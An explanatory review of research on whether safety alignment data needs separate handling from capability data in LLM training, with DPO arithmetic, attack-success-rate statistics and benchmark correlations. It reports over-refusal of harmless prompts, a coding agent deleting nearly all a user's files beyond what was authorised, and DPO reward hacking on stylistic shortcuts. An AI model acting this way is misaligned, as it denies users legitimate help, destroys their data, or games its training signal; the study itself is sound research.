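# Safety Alignment and General Capability in Training Data: Do They Need Separate Treatment?

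## What does it mean to treat safety data separately?

A large language model learns by predicting text, and its developers shape it mainly by choosing that text. Some training examples teach the model to solve equations or write programs, while others teach it to refuse a request for a bomb recipe or to ask before wiping a disk. Developers usually judge a batch of training data by how it affects the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Researchers disagree about whether those scores can also identify good safety data, and they mean different things by treating safety data "separately".

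Safety alignment is training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful actions of its own. General capability is performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, which most companies keep secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building the institute's family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

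Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each training example is a document, such as a web page, a scientific PDF, or a file of code. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and nobody marks any passage as good or bad.

Midtraining keeps the same prediction task but uses denser material, here 100 billion tokens. The Olmo team had another model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, generated variations on competition maths problems with Python solutions, and added sample conversations like those used in later stages. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens get the model used to long documents.

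In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. The chat version of Olmo 3 used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage, of which roughly 110,000 (5%) came from safety datasets.

Each example in preference training has one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Here, safety datasets supplied about 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts, or 10%.

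Reinforcement learning needs only a prompt and a way to score answers. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a maths problem, a program compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. For open-ended chat, a second language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Olmo 3's prompts for this stage fall into four groups (maths, coding, precise instruction following and chat), with no group for safety.

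### Where safety and capability overlap

Suppose someone asks, "My father takes warfarin. Can he have ibuprofen for his back?" Warfarin thins the blood, and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. A refusal would not warn them of that risk. The safe answer is the medically correct one, so an ordinary training example about drug interactions is also a safety example.

A user might tell a coding agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to "clean the folder." In its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that simple instructions like this can mask dangerous operations, including mass file deletion. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, collects user reports about a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including one from a chief executive who lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. These reports are anecdotes, and all of them involve agents running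 with full access and no sandbox, but they show why such examples are hard to classify. The agent had the skill to delete the files but misjudged what the user had authorised, and that failure could be classed as a problem of instruction following as easily as one of safety.

The third prompt, "How can I kill a Python process?", is a routine programming question. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reproduces a refusal to answer it that includes advice to handle processes "in a safe and responsible manner". Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) test for this kind of error in *XSTest* by pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous, such as "kill a person". They attribute the error to models overreacting to particular words. Better language understanding and better-chosen safety examples would both help.

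Defining capability as what a model knows and safety as how it behaves does not separate the two, because everything a model does after pretraining involves choosing good behaviour from a wide stock of knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but applies it to code quality. Its example is a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not write them.

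### How DPO learns from a pair

Many of the experiments on safety data use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Older methods first train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score. DPO skips both steps and trains on the pairs directly, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

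Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer ("win") and $y_l$ the rejected one ("lose"). The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The model in training gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT, gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities is $\Delta_w$ for the chosen answer and $\Delta_l$ for the rejected one. It measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's log-probability. The loss multiplies $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ by $\beta$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the chosen answer wins the comparison. The negative logarithm turns a probability near 1 into a loss near 0.

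The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages drift from the reference copy. When it is small, the probabilities must move further before the loss shrinks. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran trials for an earlier Allen Institute model family. They used 0.1 for plain DPO and settled on 5 for a variant that divides each log-probability by the length of the answer.

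To illustrate the arithmetic, we can use an invented pair with $\beta = 0.1$. The prompt is a request for instructions on breaking into a neighbour's house, the chosen answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer is an explanation of how to do it.

| State of the model | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Shift of chosen | Shift of rejected | β × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
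| Before DPO | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After DPO, case A | −30 | −55 | +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.049 |
| After DPO, case B | −50 | −95 | −10 | −60 | 5 | 0.007 |

Before training, the model matches its reference copy, so both shifts are zero and the loss is log 2, even though the harmful answer is more likely than the refusal. In case A, the refusal has become more likely and the break-in guide much less likely, as intended. Case B has the lowest loss, even though the refusal is now about 22,000 times less likely than at the start, because the break-in guide's probability fell even further. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, and the pair doesn't directly limit what those answers are.

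A small loss also doesn't show what the model has learned, because the formula has no term for why one answer is better. If the chosen answers share a polished style and the rejected ones don't, making that style more likely will lower the loss, whether or not the model's handling of burglary improves. Once the two answers in a pair are easy to tell apart, the pair soon contributes little to training. In case A, the weight on its update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.047.

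### How researchers measure the result

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The rate depends heavily on how answers are judged. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade 100 answers to prompts from the AdvBench collection on a scale of 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s as harmful. They also computed an older version of ASR, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. For one of their models, the older version gave 89% and the GPT-4o version gave 3%.

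Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless, so neither ASR nor the over-refusal rate means much without the other. On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% and partly refused another 22%. A model from Mistral refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts in the contrast set.

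The general benchmarks that recur in this field are simpler to describe.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects |
| ARC | Multiple-choice science questions at school level |
| HellaSwag | Picking the sensible continuation of an everyday description |
| Winogrande | Deciding which of two nouns fits an ambiguous sentence |
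| TruthfulQA | Questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in mathematics |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions |
| HumanEval | Completing short Python functions, which a program then runs against tests |
| IFEval | Obeying instructions that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs |

Lambert and colleagues list TruthfulQA under knowledge, but a reader who counts honesty as part of safety could list it under safety instead.

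### Five kinds of separate treatment

A developer can treat safety data separately in at least five ways, and can adopt any one without the rest.

1. Separate selection rules. For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, safety prompts included, the team took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. On a maths problem the larger model is more often right. That its answer to a harmful prompt is also the safer one is a further assumption, and a developer who doubts it would pick safety pairs by another rule.

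2. Separate sources of answers. Someone or something has to write the example answers: a person, a stronger model, or the model in training itself. Where the existing answers in a safety dataset came from weaker models, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new ones, as they did for other kinds of prompt. Separate treatment would mean a different author for the safety answers.

3. Separate labels or rewards. The GPT-4o judge that labelled Tülu 3's preference data marked each answer for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Harmlessness was not on the list, and a well-judged refusal might do poorly on the first two. The alternative is to score harm on its own scale, and some developers train one model to reward help and another to penalise harm.

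4. Separate stages or parameters. Safety examples might come last, after everything else, or much earlier than usual; *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) looks for the roots of good and bad behaviour in what the pretraining text contains about AI. A developer can also confine what the examples teach to a small set of added weights, as LoRA does by learning a low-rank change and leaving the original weights fixed.

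5. Separate tests. This asks least of a developer, but even here practice is uneven. Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of tests out of sight during development, to check that they had not tuned their models to the first set. It covered every skill except safety. The scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for their midtraining mixes cover question answering, maths and code, so a mix that made later safety training harder would have shown no sign of it there.

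### Safety as one more skill

A simpler, opposing view is that safety is a skill like any other and responds to the same good practice: varied prompts, careful answers, and tests after each change. Lambert and colleagues took this approach, listing safety among their "core skills" beside maths and coding. When a skill lagged, they gathered data for it and adjusted the mix. After SFT, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on a set of six safety tests, against 70.7 for a model trained on their previous mix. Its GSM8K score was also higher, at 76.2 against 60.4.

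They also removed one kind of data at a time. Without the safety examples, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the other eleven scores fell by about half a point. They conclude that safety data is "generally orthogonal" to the rest. But maths data behaved in much the same way. Without it, GSM8K lost 12 points and safety did not suffer, so the safety result alone doesn't show that safety data needs separate treatment. Trade-offs also occur outside safety. When the Olmo team tried a midtraining mix made up mostly of maths, code and reasoning, the maths score rose by 3.5 points and scores on non-scientific multiple-choice questions fell by nearly 8.

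On this view, each skill already gets some treatment of its own. For example, maths has answer checkers and code has test suites. Safety would also need its own prompts and tests, but it wouldn't need a special theory of what makes an example good.

The later stages of Tülu 3's training are harder to reconcile with the simpler view. From SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model's overall average rose from 60.6 to 65.1, while its safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5. Part of the change was welcome, because accuracy on XSTest, which penalises over-refusal, rose by three points. But on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, the score fell from 88.3 to 62.0. A defender of the simpler view can answer that the HumanEval score also fell, and that any skill will fade if later stages reward other things. That answer is reasonable,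 but even if it is right, a rising average can hide the loss.

Wang and colleagues go further, writing that safety alignment "requires special consideration in how we create and select preference data". They base this on an experiment in which they changed only where the answers in the preference pairs came from. General scores barely changed, while the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely.

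## Can safety shift while general benchmarks stay flat?

Wang and colleagues gave six open models the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two come from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. UltraFeedback is a general collection with answers from 17 models. SafeRLHF is a safety collection with two answers to each prompt and labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer.

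Each model then went through three passes of direct preference optimization (DPO) on 10,000 preference pairs. In the safety experiment, every recipe used the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, but the recipes differed in where the two answers came from and in who or what picked the preferred one.

| Recipe | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC+Self | The one people preferred in SafeRLHF | The model's own | 57% |
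| Stronger+Self | From a larger open model | The model's own | 55% |
| GPT4o+Self | From GPT-4o | The model's own | 54% |
| Peer+RM | Best answer from the six small models | Worst answer from the same six | 28% |
| Human-labelled | The one people preferred in SafeRLHF | The one people rejected in SafeRLHF | 26% |
| All+RM | Best answer from 11 models, GPT-4o included | Worst answer from the same 11 | 22% |
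| Self+RM | Best of the model's own answers | Worst of the model's own answers | 14% |

HC stands for "human-chosen". In the recipes marked RM, a reward model ranked the answers. The last column is the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the six models.

Self+RM gave the lowest ASR for every model. When the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, the models still answered more than half of the harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated the safety experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, and Self+RM was again the safest.

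They also built pairs from general prompts in the same ways and tested the resulting models on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande. The average of those five scores hardly depended on how the pairs were built.

| Model | General average, lowest to highest | ASR, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52–53% | 10–53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56–58% | 16–64% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 52–54% | 1–33% |
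| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 50–51% | 3–62% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 61–62% | 27–69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63% | 29–68% |

A developer choosing a recipe for Qwen-2.5-7B by its general average would have had nothing to go on, because all seven scored 63%.

### What 100 test prompts can settle

Each ASR rests on the first 100 prompts in AdvBench, so one more harmful answer moves the rate by a full point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a score would vary from one such sample to another. For a rate $p$ on $n$ questions, and for the difference between two rates, it is

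$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 10% with Self+RM and 53% with GPT4o+Self, with standard errors of 3 and 5 points respectively. The 43-point difference is far more than the 95% margin of error, which is about 11 points. Other differences in the results are much less certain.

| Model and recipes | ASRs | Difference | 95% interval |
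|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B: Self+RM, GPT4o+Self | 10%, 53% | 43 points | 32 to 54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: human-labelled, GPT4o+Self | 41%, 66% | 25 points | 12 to 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: Self+RM, Peer+RM | 16%, 26% | 10 points | −1 to 21 |
| Qwen-2-7B: Self+RM, All+RM | 27%, 30% | 3 points | −10 to 16 |

For all six models, Self+RM is clearly safer than the three direct pairings (HC+Self, GPT4o+Self and Stronger+Self), which pair an answer from another source with the model's own without ranking them. Its lead over the next-best recipe is clear only for Llama-2-7B. Still, it ranked first for all six, which would be unlikely if the recipes were equally good.

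The calculation is too cautious in one respect, because it doesn't account for every version of a model answering the same 100 prompts. Miller recommends comparing such scores prompt by prompt, since models tend to do badly on the same questions. If the two sets of results for Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of a little over 0.2, the 10-point gap would count as clear too. Wang and colleagues' tables give only the totals, so a reader can't check the correlation.

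In other respects, the calculation understates the uncertainty. If several of the 100 prompts are very similar, the test provides less information than 100 independent prompts would. Miller found that accounting for such overlap tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the error calculated here were 60% too small, the true error would be two and a half times as large. The 43-point gap would still be statistically significant, but the 25-point gap would not.

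The formula is also unreliable near zero. On Mistral-7B-v0.1, four of the recipes had ASRs of 1%, 3%, 4% and 4%. For one harmful answer in 100, the formula gives an interval from −1% to 3%, but a rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this kind of interval is usually much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact calculation for the same result gives an interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, so these results are too imprecise to rank the four recipes.

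The tables give one figure for each model and recipe and don't show how much the results would differ if the same training were run again.

### What the judge counts as harmful

These rates count only the answers that GPT-4o graded 5 out of 5. The ranking changes under the older measure, which is based on stock refusal phrases. All+RM then beats Self+RM on five of the six models and ties with it on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, All+RM scores 12% and Self+RM 68%, compared with 5% and 3% under GPT-4o grading. On Llama-2-7B, Self+RM (66%) is slightly worse than GPT4o+Self (64%) by the older measure.

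The sample answers that Wang and colleagues print for Llama-2-7B suggest why the two measures disagree. Asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the All+RM model begins its answer with "Sorry, but I can't complete this task." The Self+RM model answers that the instruction is inappropriate for the platform and refers the user to the terms of service. Both are refusals, but a list of stock phrases is much more likely to catch the apology. All+RM draws partly on answers from GPT-4o and other polished chat models, so training on it may have taught the stock wording better without making the model any safer. The GPT-4o judge is the more believable measure, and its average grades also put Self+RM first on all six models, so the result doesn't depend on counting only the 5s.

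The scores of 5 are somewhat suspect. Three of the sample answers to the same request received a 5, and none of them contains any code. One describes a script written in "an unspecified programming language", and another lists what such a script should be able to do. The answers are unsafe because the model went along with the request, but they would be of little use to an attacker. A high ASR in this experiment is therefore better evidence that the model will comply with harmful requests than that it can provide real help with them.

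AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, and Wang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so Self+RM might have produced careful models or models that also refuse many ordinary requests. Safety training of this kind can make models less helpful. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF pairs and found that one way of filtering the pairs greatly improved safety but reduced helpfulness.

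### Pairs that are too easy

To explain the results, Wang and colleagues compared training with GPT4o+Self and with Self+RM. With GPT4o+Self, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With Self+RM, it fell slowly and remained fairly high. They call the fast drop a sign of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective without learning what it was meant to teach. By their account, the model learned to tell GPT-4o's style from its own, which was enough to get nearly every pair right.

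The idea is plausible because DPO changes the model very little on a pair once its two answers are easy to tell apart. If style alone makes them easy to tell apart, most of the three passes over the data will have little effect, even if the answers also differ greatly in safety.

Next, they trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, to measure how easy the pairs were to separate. On GPT4o+Self, scores clustered tightly around 1 for chosen answers and 0 for rejected answers, with almost no overlap, while on Self+RM the two groups overlapped. They then plotted the classifier's loss against ASR for all six models. ASR was lowest at moderate loss and higher when the classifier separated the pairs very easily or could hardly separate them. They interpret this to mean that models learn style from very easy pairs and get too weak a signal from very hard ones, so moderate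 separability is best.

This analysis is limited because a linear classifier can pick up any difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including the difference in safety that the model is meant to learn. Suppose the chosen answer politely refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the rejected answer explains it. A classifier should easily separate thousands of such pairs, and they are just what a safety dataset is supposed to contain. High separability alone therefore doesn't show whether the model could have relied on a superficial difference instead. The recipes also differ in several ways at once, so the curve shows only a correlation across recipes. A stronger test would keep the authors and labels fixed and vary only the separability.

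Wang and colleagues tried to find the shortcut by removing one possible cue at a time from the HC+Self data, whose ASR of 51% matches that of Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the HC+Self pairs | What they did | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 51% |
| Length | Matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Format | Deleted list symbols, speaker labels and leftover markers | 60% |
| Relevance | Kept only pairs where GPT-4 rated both answers equally relevant | 53% |

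None of these changes helped much, and Wang and colleagues conclude that "more complex, latent factors are at play". The results leave the shortcut unidentified but don't refute the theory. With 100 prompts and rates near 50%, a change has to reach about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Wang and colleagues also never removed all three cues together, so a model that lost one could still use the other two.

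A loss near zero is poor evidence of safety, as both *More is Less* and *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) report. The latter describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests, including one with preference pairs from an existing dataset and one with the model's own answers. None of them reversed the model's compliance, and the paper warns that DPO "can train perfectly and change behavior by zero" when the dataset is small and the model's existing habit is strong.

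There is also good evidence that safety can fall at the other end of the curve, where the two answers are too alike. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes DPO on pairs generated by models that already refused most harmful requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make the model refuse. As in case B of the burglary example, the chosen refusals became less likely. In a simpler experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

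### Same chosen answers, different rejected ones

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. Later work has taken up that idea, but Wang and colleagues' results for human-labelled pairs complicate it. Other models wrote both answers in those pairs, so the data is entirely off-policy. Yet on all six models, the human-labelled pairs beat all three direct pairings, even though half the answers in a direct pairing are the model's own.

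The most telling comparison is between the human-labelled pairs and HC+Self. Both use the answers people preferred in SafeRLHF as the chosen answers. They differ only in the rejected answers, which come from SafeRLHF in the human-labelled pairs and from the model being trained in HC+Self. Switching from HC+Self to the human-labelled pairs cut the ASR by between 27 and 37 points, depending on the model. The source of the chosen answers can't explain this drop, because it was the same in both recipes.

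One possible explanation is that a difference in style between the two answers in a pair interferes with what the model learns from them. Both answers in a SafeRLHF pair come from closely related models derived from Alpaca, so they should be similar in style. HC+Self pairs an Alpaca answer with one from a different model, such as Qwen.

Bad labels could do the same damage. The direct pairings always mark the model's own answer as rejected. These models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their answers to harmful prompts were presumably refusals, and each of those pairs trained the model against its own refusal. Human labels and reward models both rank answers by their content, and the four recipes that use either one are the four safest. Wang and colleagues describe versions of GPT4o+Self and Stronger+Self in which a reward model picks the best and worst answers. Results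 for those versions would help separate the two explanations, but the tables don't include any.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* offers some evidence that the labels matter a good deal. The paper's safety rate is the share of answers that a separate evaluation model judged safe.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on SafeRLHF pairs | 55.4% |
| The same, after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% |
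| Also without pairs where both answers are unsafe | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs where both answers are safe | 95.8% |

When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO still treats one of them as the good example. Removing those pairs added 9 points. Removing the pairs with two safe answers added another 15, leaving only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Only the second removal hurt helpfulness, because the model learns which safe answers are more useful from the pairs it removed. A bigger gap between chosen and rejected answers can therefore improve safety, as long as the gap is in safety itself.

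The same researchers also had the model write both answers and used a reward model to label them, much as in Self+RM. One round gave a safety rate of 86.7%, below the 95.8% from the filtered SafeRLHF pairs, which were well labelled but came from other models. A second round, with new answers from the updated model, reached 99.7%.

The tables also have no row for the models after SFT and before DPO. Wang and colleagues write that the direct pairings degrade safety, but without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether those recipes made the models less safe or failed to make them safer.

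### No model took both tests

A more basic problem with contrasting flat general scores and volatile safety scores is that they come from different models. The general scores come from models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, and the ASRs come from models trained on SafeRLHF prompts. Applying seven recipes to six models therefore gives 42 models with a general score and 42 others with a safety score. An appendix shows answers from several of the safety-trained models side by side, but only for one harmful prompt and without general scores.

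The tables therefore don't show any single model whose safety collapsed while its general ability held steady. The Self+RM models may well have lost some general ability while reaching a low ASR, or a model trained on GPT-4o's answers to everyday prompts may well have remained safe. Running the five benchmarks on the 42 safety-trained models and AdvBench on the other 42 would have settled both questions.

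Scores on individual general benchmarks also changed more than their averages. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, replacing the original UltraFeedback pairs with GPT4o+Self lowered the MMLU score from 47% to 37% and raised the TruthfulQA score from 39% to 50%. These changes nearly cancel, and the overall average moves by only one point. On Llama-3.1-8B, Stronger+Self lowered the ARC score from 52% to 46%.

On all six models, GPT4o+Self scored 4 to 11 points higher than Self+RM on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Yet GPT4o+Self had one of the worst safety records. Wang and colleagues treat TruthfulQA as a general benchmark, so by their classification a general benchmark moved along with safety. If it counts as a safety test instead, the choice of author moved two kinds of safety in opposite directions.

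These differences don't give data from several models an overall advantage. The abstract of *More is Less* says such data "enhances performance on general tasks", but the averages in the tables are level, and the body of the paper calls them comparable.

### One model, both tests

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 preference datasets by using DPO to train a separate copy of the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on each one. Every copy was evaluated on the same tests. The safety score combines ToxiGen, which uses prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, with XSTest, so a model also loses points for refusing harmless requests.

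| Test category | Before DPO | Lowest of the 14 | Highest of the 14 | After Chatbot Arena 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 54.7 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 58.1 | 93.1 | 67.3 |

The last column is the clearest example in this literature of what Wang and colleagues set out to show. Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. After training on votes from 2023, the model did as well as before or better in every category except safety, where it lost more than 24 points. Its average over the other five categories rose by about 2 points, so a developer looking only at those would have considered the dataset an improvement.

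A single model's safety can fall steeply while its general scores hold or rise, but only two of the 14 datasets, both from Chatbot Arena, caused a large fall in safety. The other 12 left the safety score between 89.5 and 93.1, a much narrower spread than they produced in truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If they are right, the labels caused the fall in safety by rewarding those answers.

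Using several models to write the answers doesn't seem to be the cause here. Chatbot Arena draws on about 20 models and UltraFeedback on 17, yet training on UltraFeedback gave a safety score of 91.9 or 92.1, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. They also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Pairs from the strongest group gave a safety score of 90.1, the middle group 91.5 and the weakest 90.4. Both answers in each pair came from the same group, so no pair compared a strong model with a weak one. This is consistent with the view that a mismatch within the pair does more harm than a strong author, but the support is only indirect because UltraFeedback is not a safety dataset.

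The training method matters as well as the data. Ivison and colleagues also trained on the same Chatbot Arena 2023 votes with PPO, an older type of reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. The safety score fell to 79.4, a drop about half as large as with DPO.

MMLU stayed within a single point across all 14 datasets in the table, which Ivison and colleagues take to mean that preference training does little to teach a model new facts. Across the same datasets, coding and instruction following each varied by 9 points and truthfulness by nearly 15. MMLU predicted these scores no better than it predicted safety.

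In *More is Less*, four of the five general benchmarks are multiple choice, while the safety test requires a written answer. Preference training changes how a model writes its answers, so it isn't surprising that the safety results moved more. The contrast might have been smaller if the general benchmarks had included mathematics, coding or instruction following.

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on five public preference datasets, keeping all the training settings fixed. The average over 14 benchmarks ranged only from 50.2 to 54.0, and MMLU from 60.0 to 63.5. But MATH ranged from 14.9 to 22.7, IFEval from 69.9 to 80.4 and HumanEval from 59.2 to 70.7. Even ARC, a multiple-choice test, ranged from 45.1 to 57.9. The dataset made up entirely of code produced the best HumanEval score and the worst ARC score, which the overall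 average doesn't show. The five datasets differ in their prompts as well as their answers, so who wrote or ranked the answers doesn't explain all of the spread.

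## Do safety scores simply follow general capability?

If more capable models were also safer, a developer could choose safety data by general benchmarks. The best evidence that they are safer comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied largely track general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

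### How the capabilities score works

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and Winogrande. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that one with a wide spread of scores would not dominate, and then ran a principal component analysis. With 12 scores, each model is a point in a 12-dimensional space, and the first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

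$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight the analysis gives that benchmark. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

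For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues reversed the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then computed the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and capabilities scores. This measure compares only how the two scores rank the models, and it is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

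| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models that outperform people) | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Static adversarial robustness (fixed sets of tricky inputs) | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
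| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) | RMS calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 |
| Dynamic adversarial robustness (jailbreaks) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Weaponization risk | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

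The calibration figure is a correlation with MMLU accuracy instead of the capabilities score, and it depends heavily on the measure of calibration. It rises from 0.20 to 0.96 with the Brier score, another common measure. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score also includes a penalty of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The first model therefore gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.09, where lower is better.

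The result for weaponization follows almost directly from the design of the test. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the reversed scale gives a lower safety score for more correct answers. More capable models know more, so they score as less safe, whether or not they would share that knowledge with an attacker.

The "around half" figure also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Training on those votes made Tülu 2 much less safe in Ivison and colleagues' experiment. The jailbreak tests come closest to measuring whether models refuse harmful requests, and more capable models did no better on them and perhaps slightly worse. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction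 to be distinguishable from zero, and only one of the three attacks reaches it. So even *Safetywashing* gives a developer no reason to rely on general scores for refusal.

### Newer models and tests

In the widest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave reliable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability tests than with other kinds of safety test, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. This pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

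Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful prompts tended to do worse on harmless ones. The average correlation between the two kinds of score was −0.42 (−0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones). They also found that safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked models differently, so there is no single safety ranking for capability to predict.

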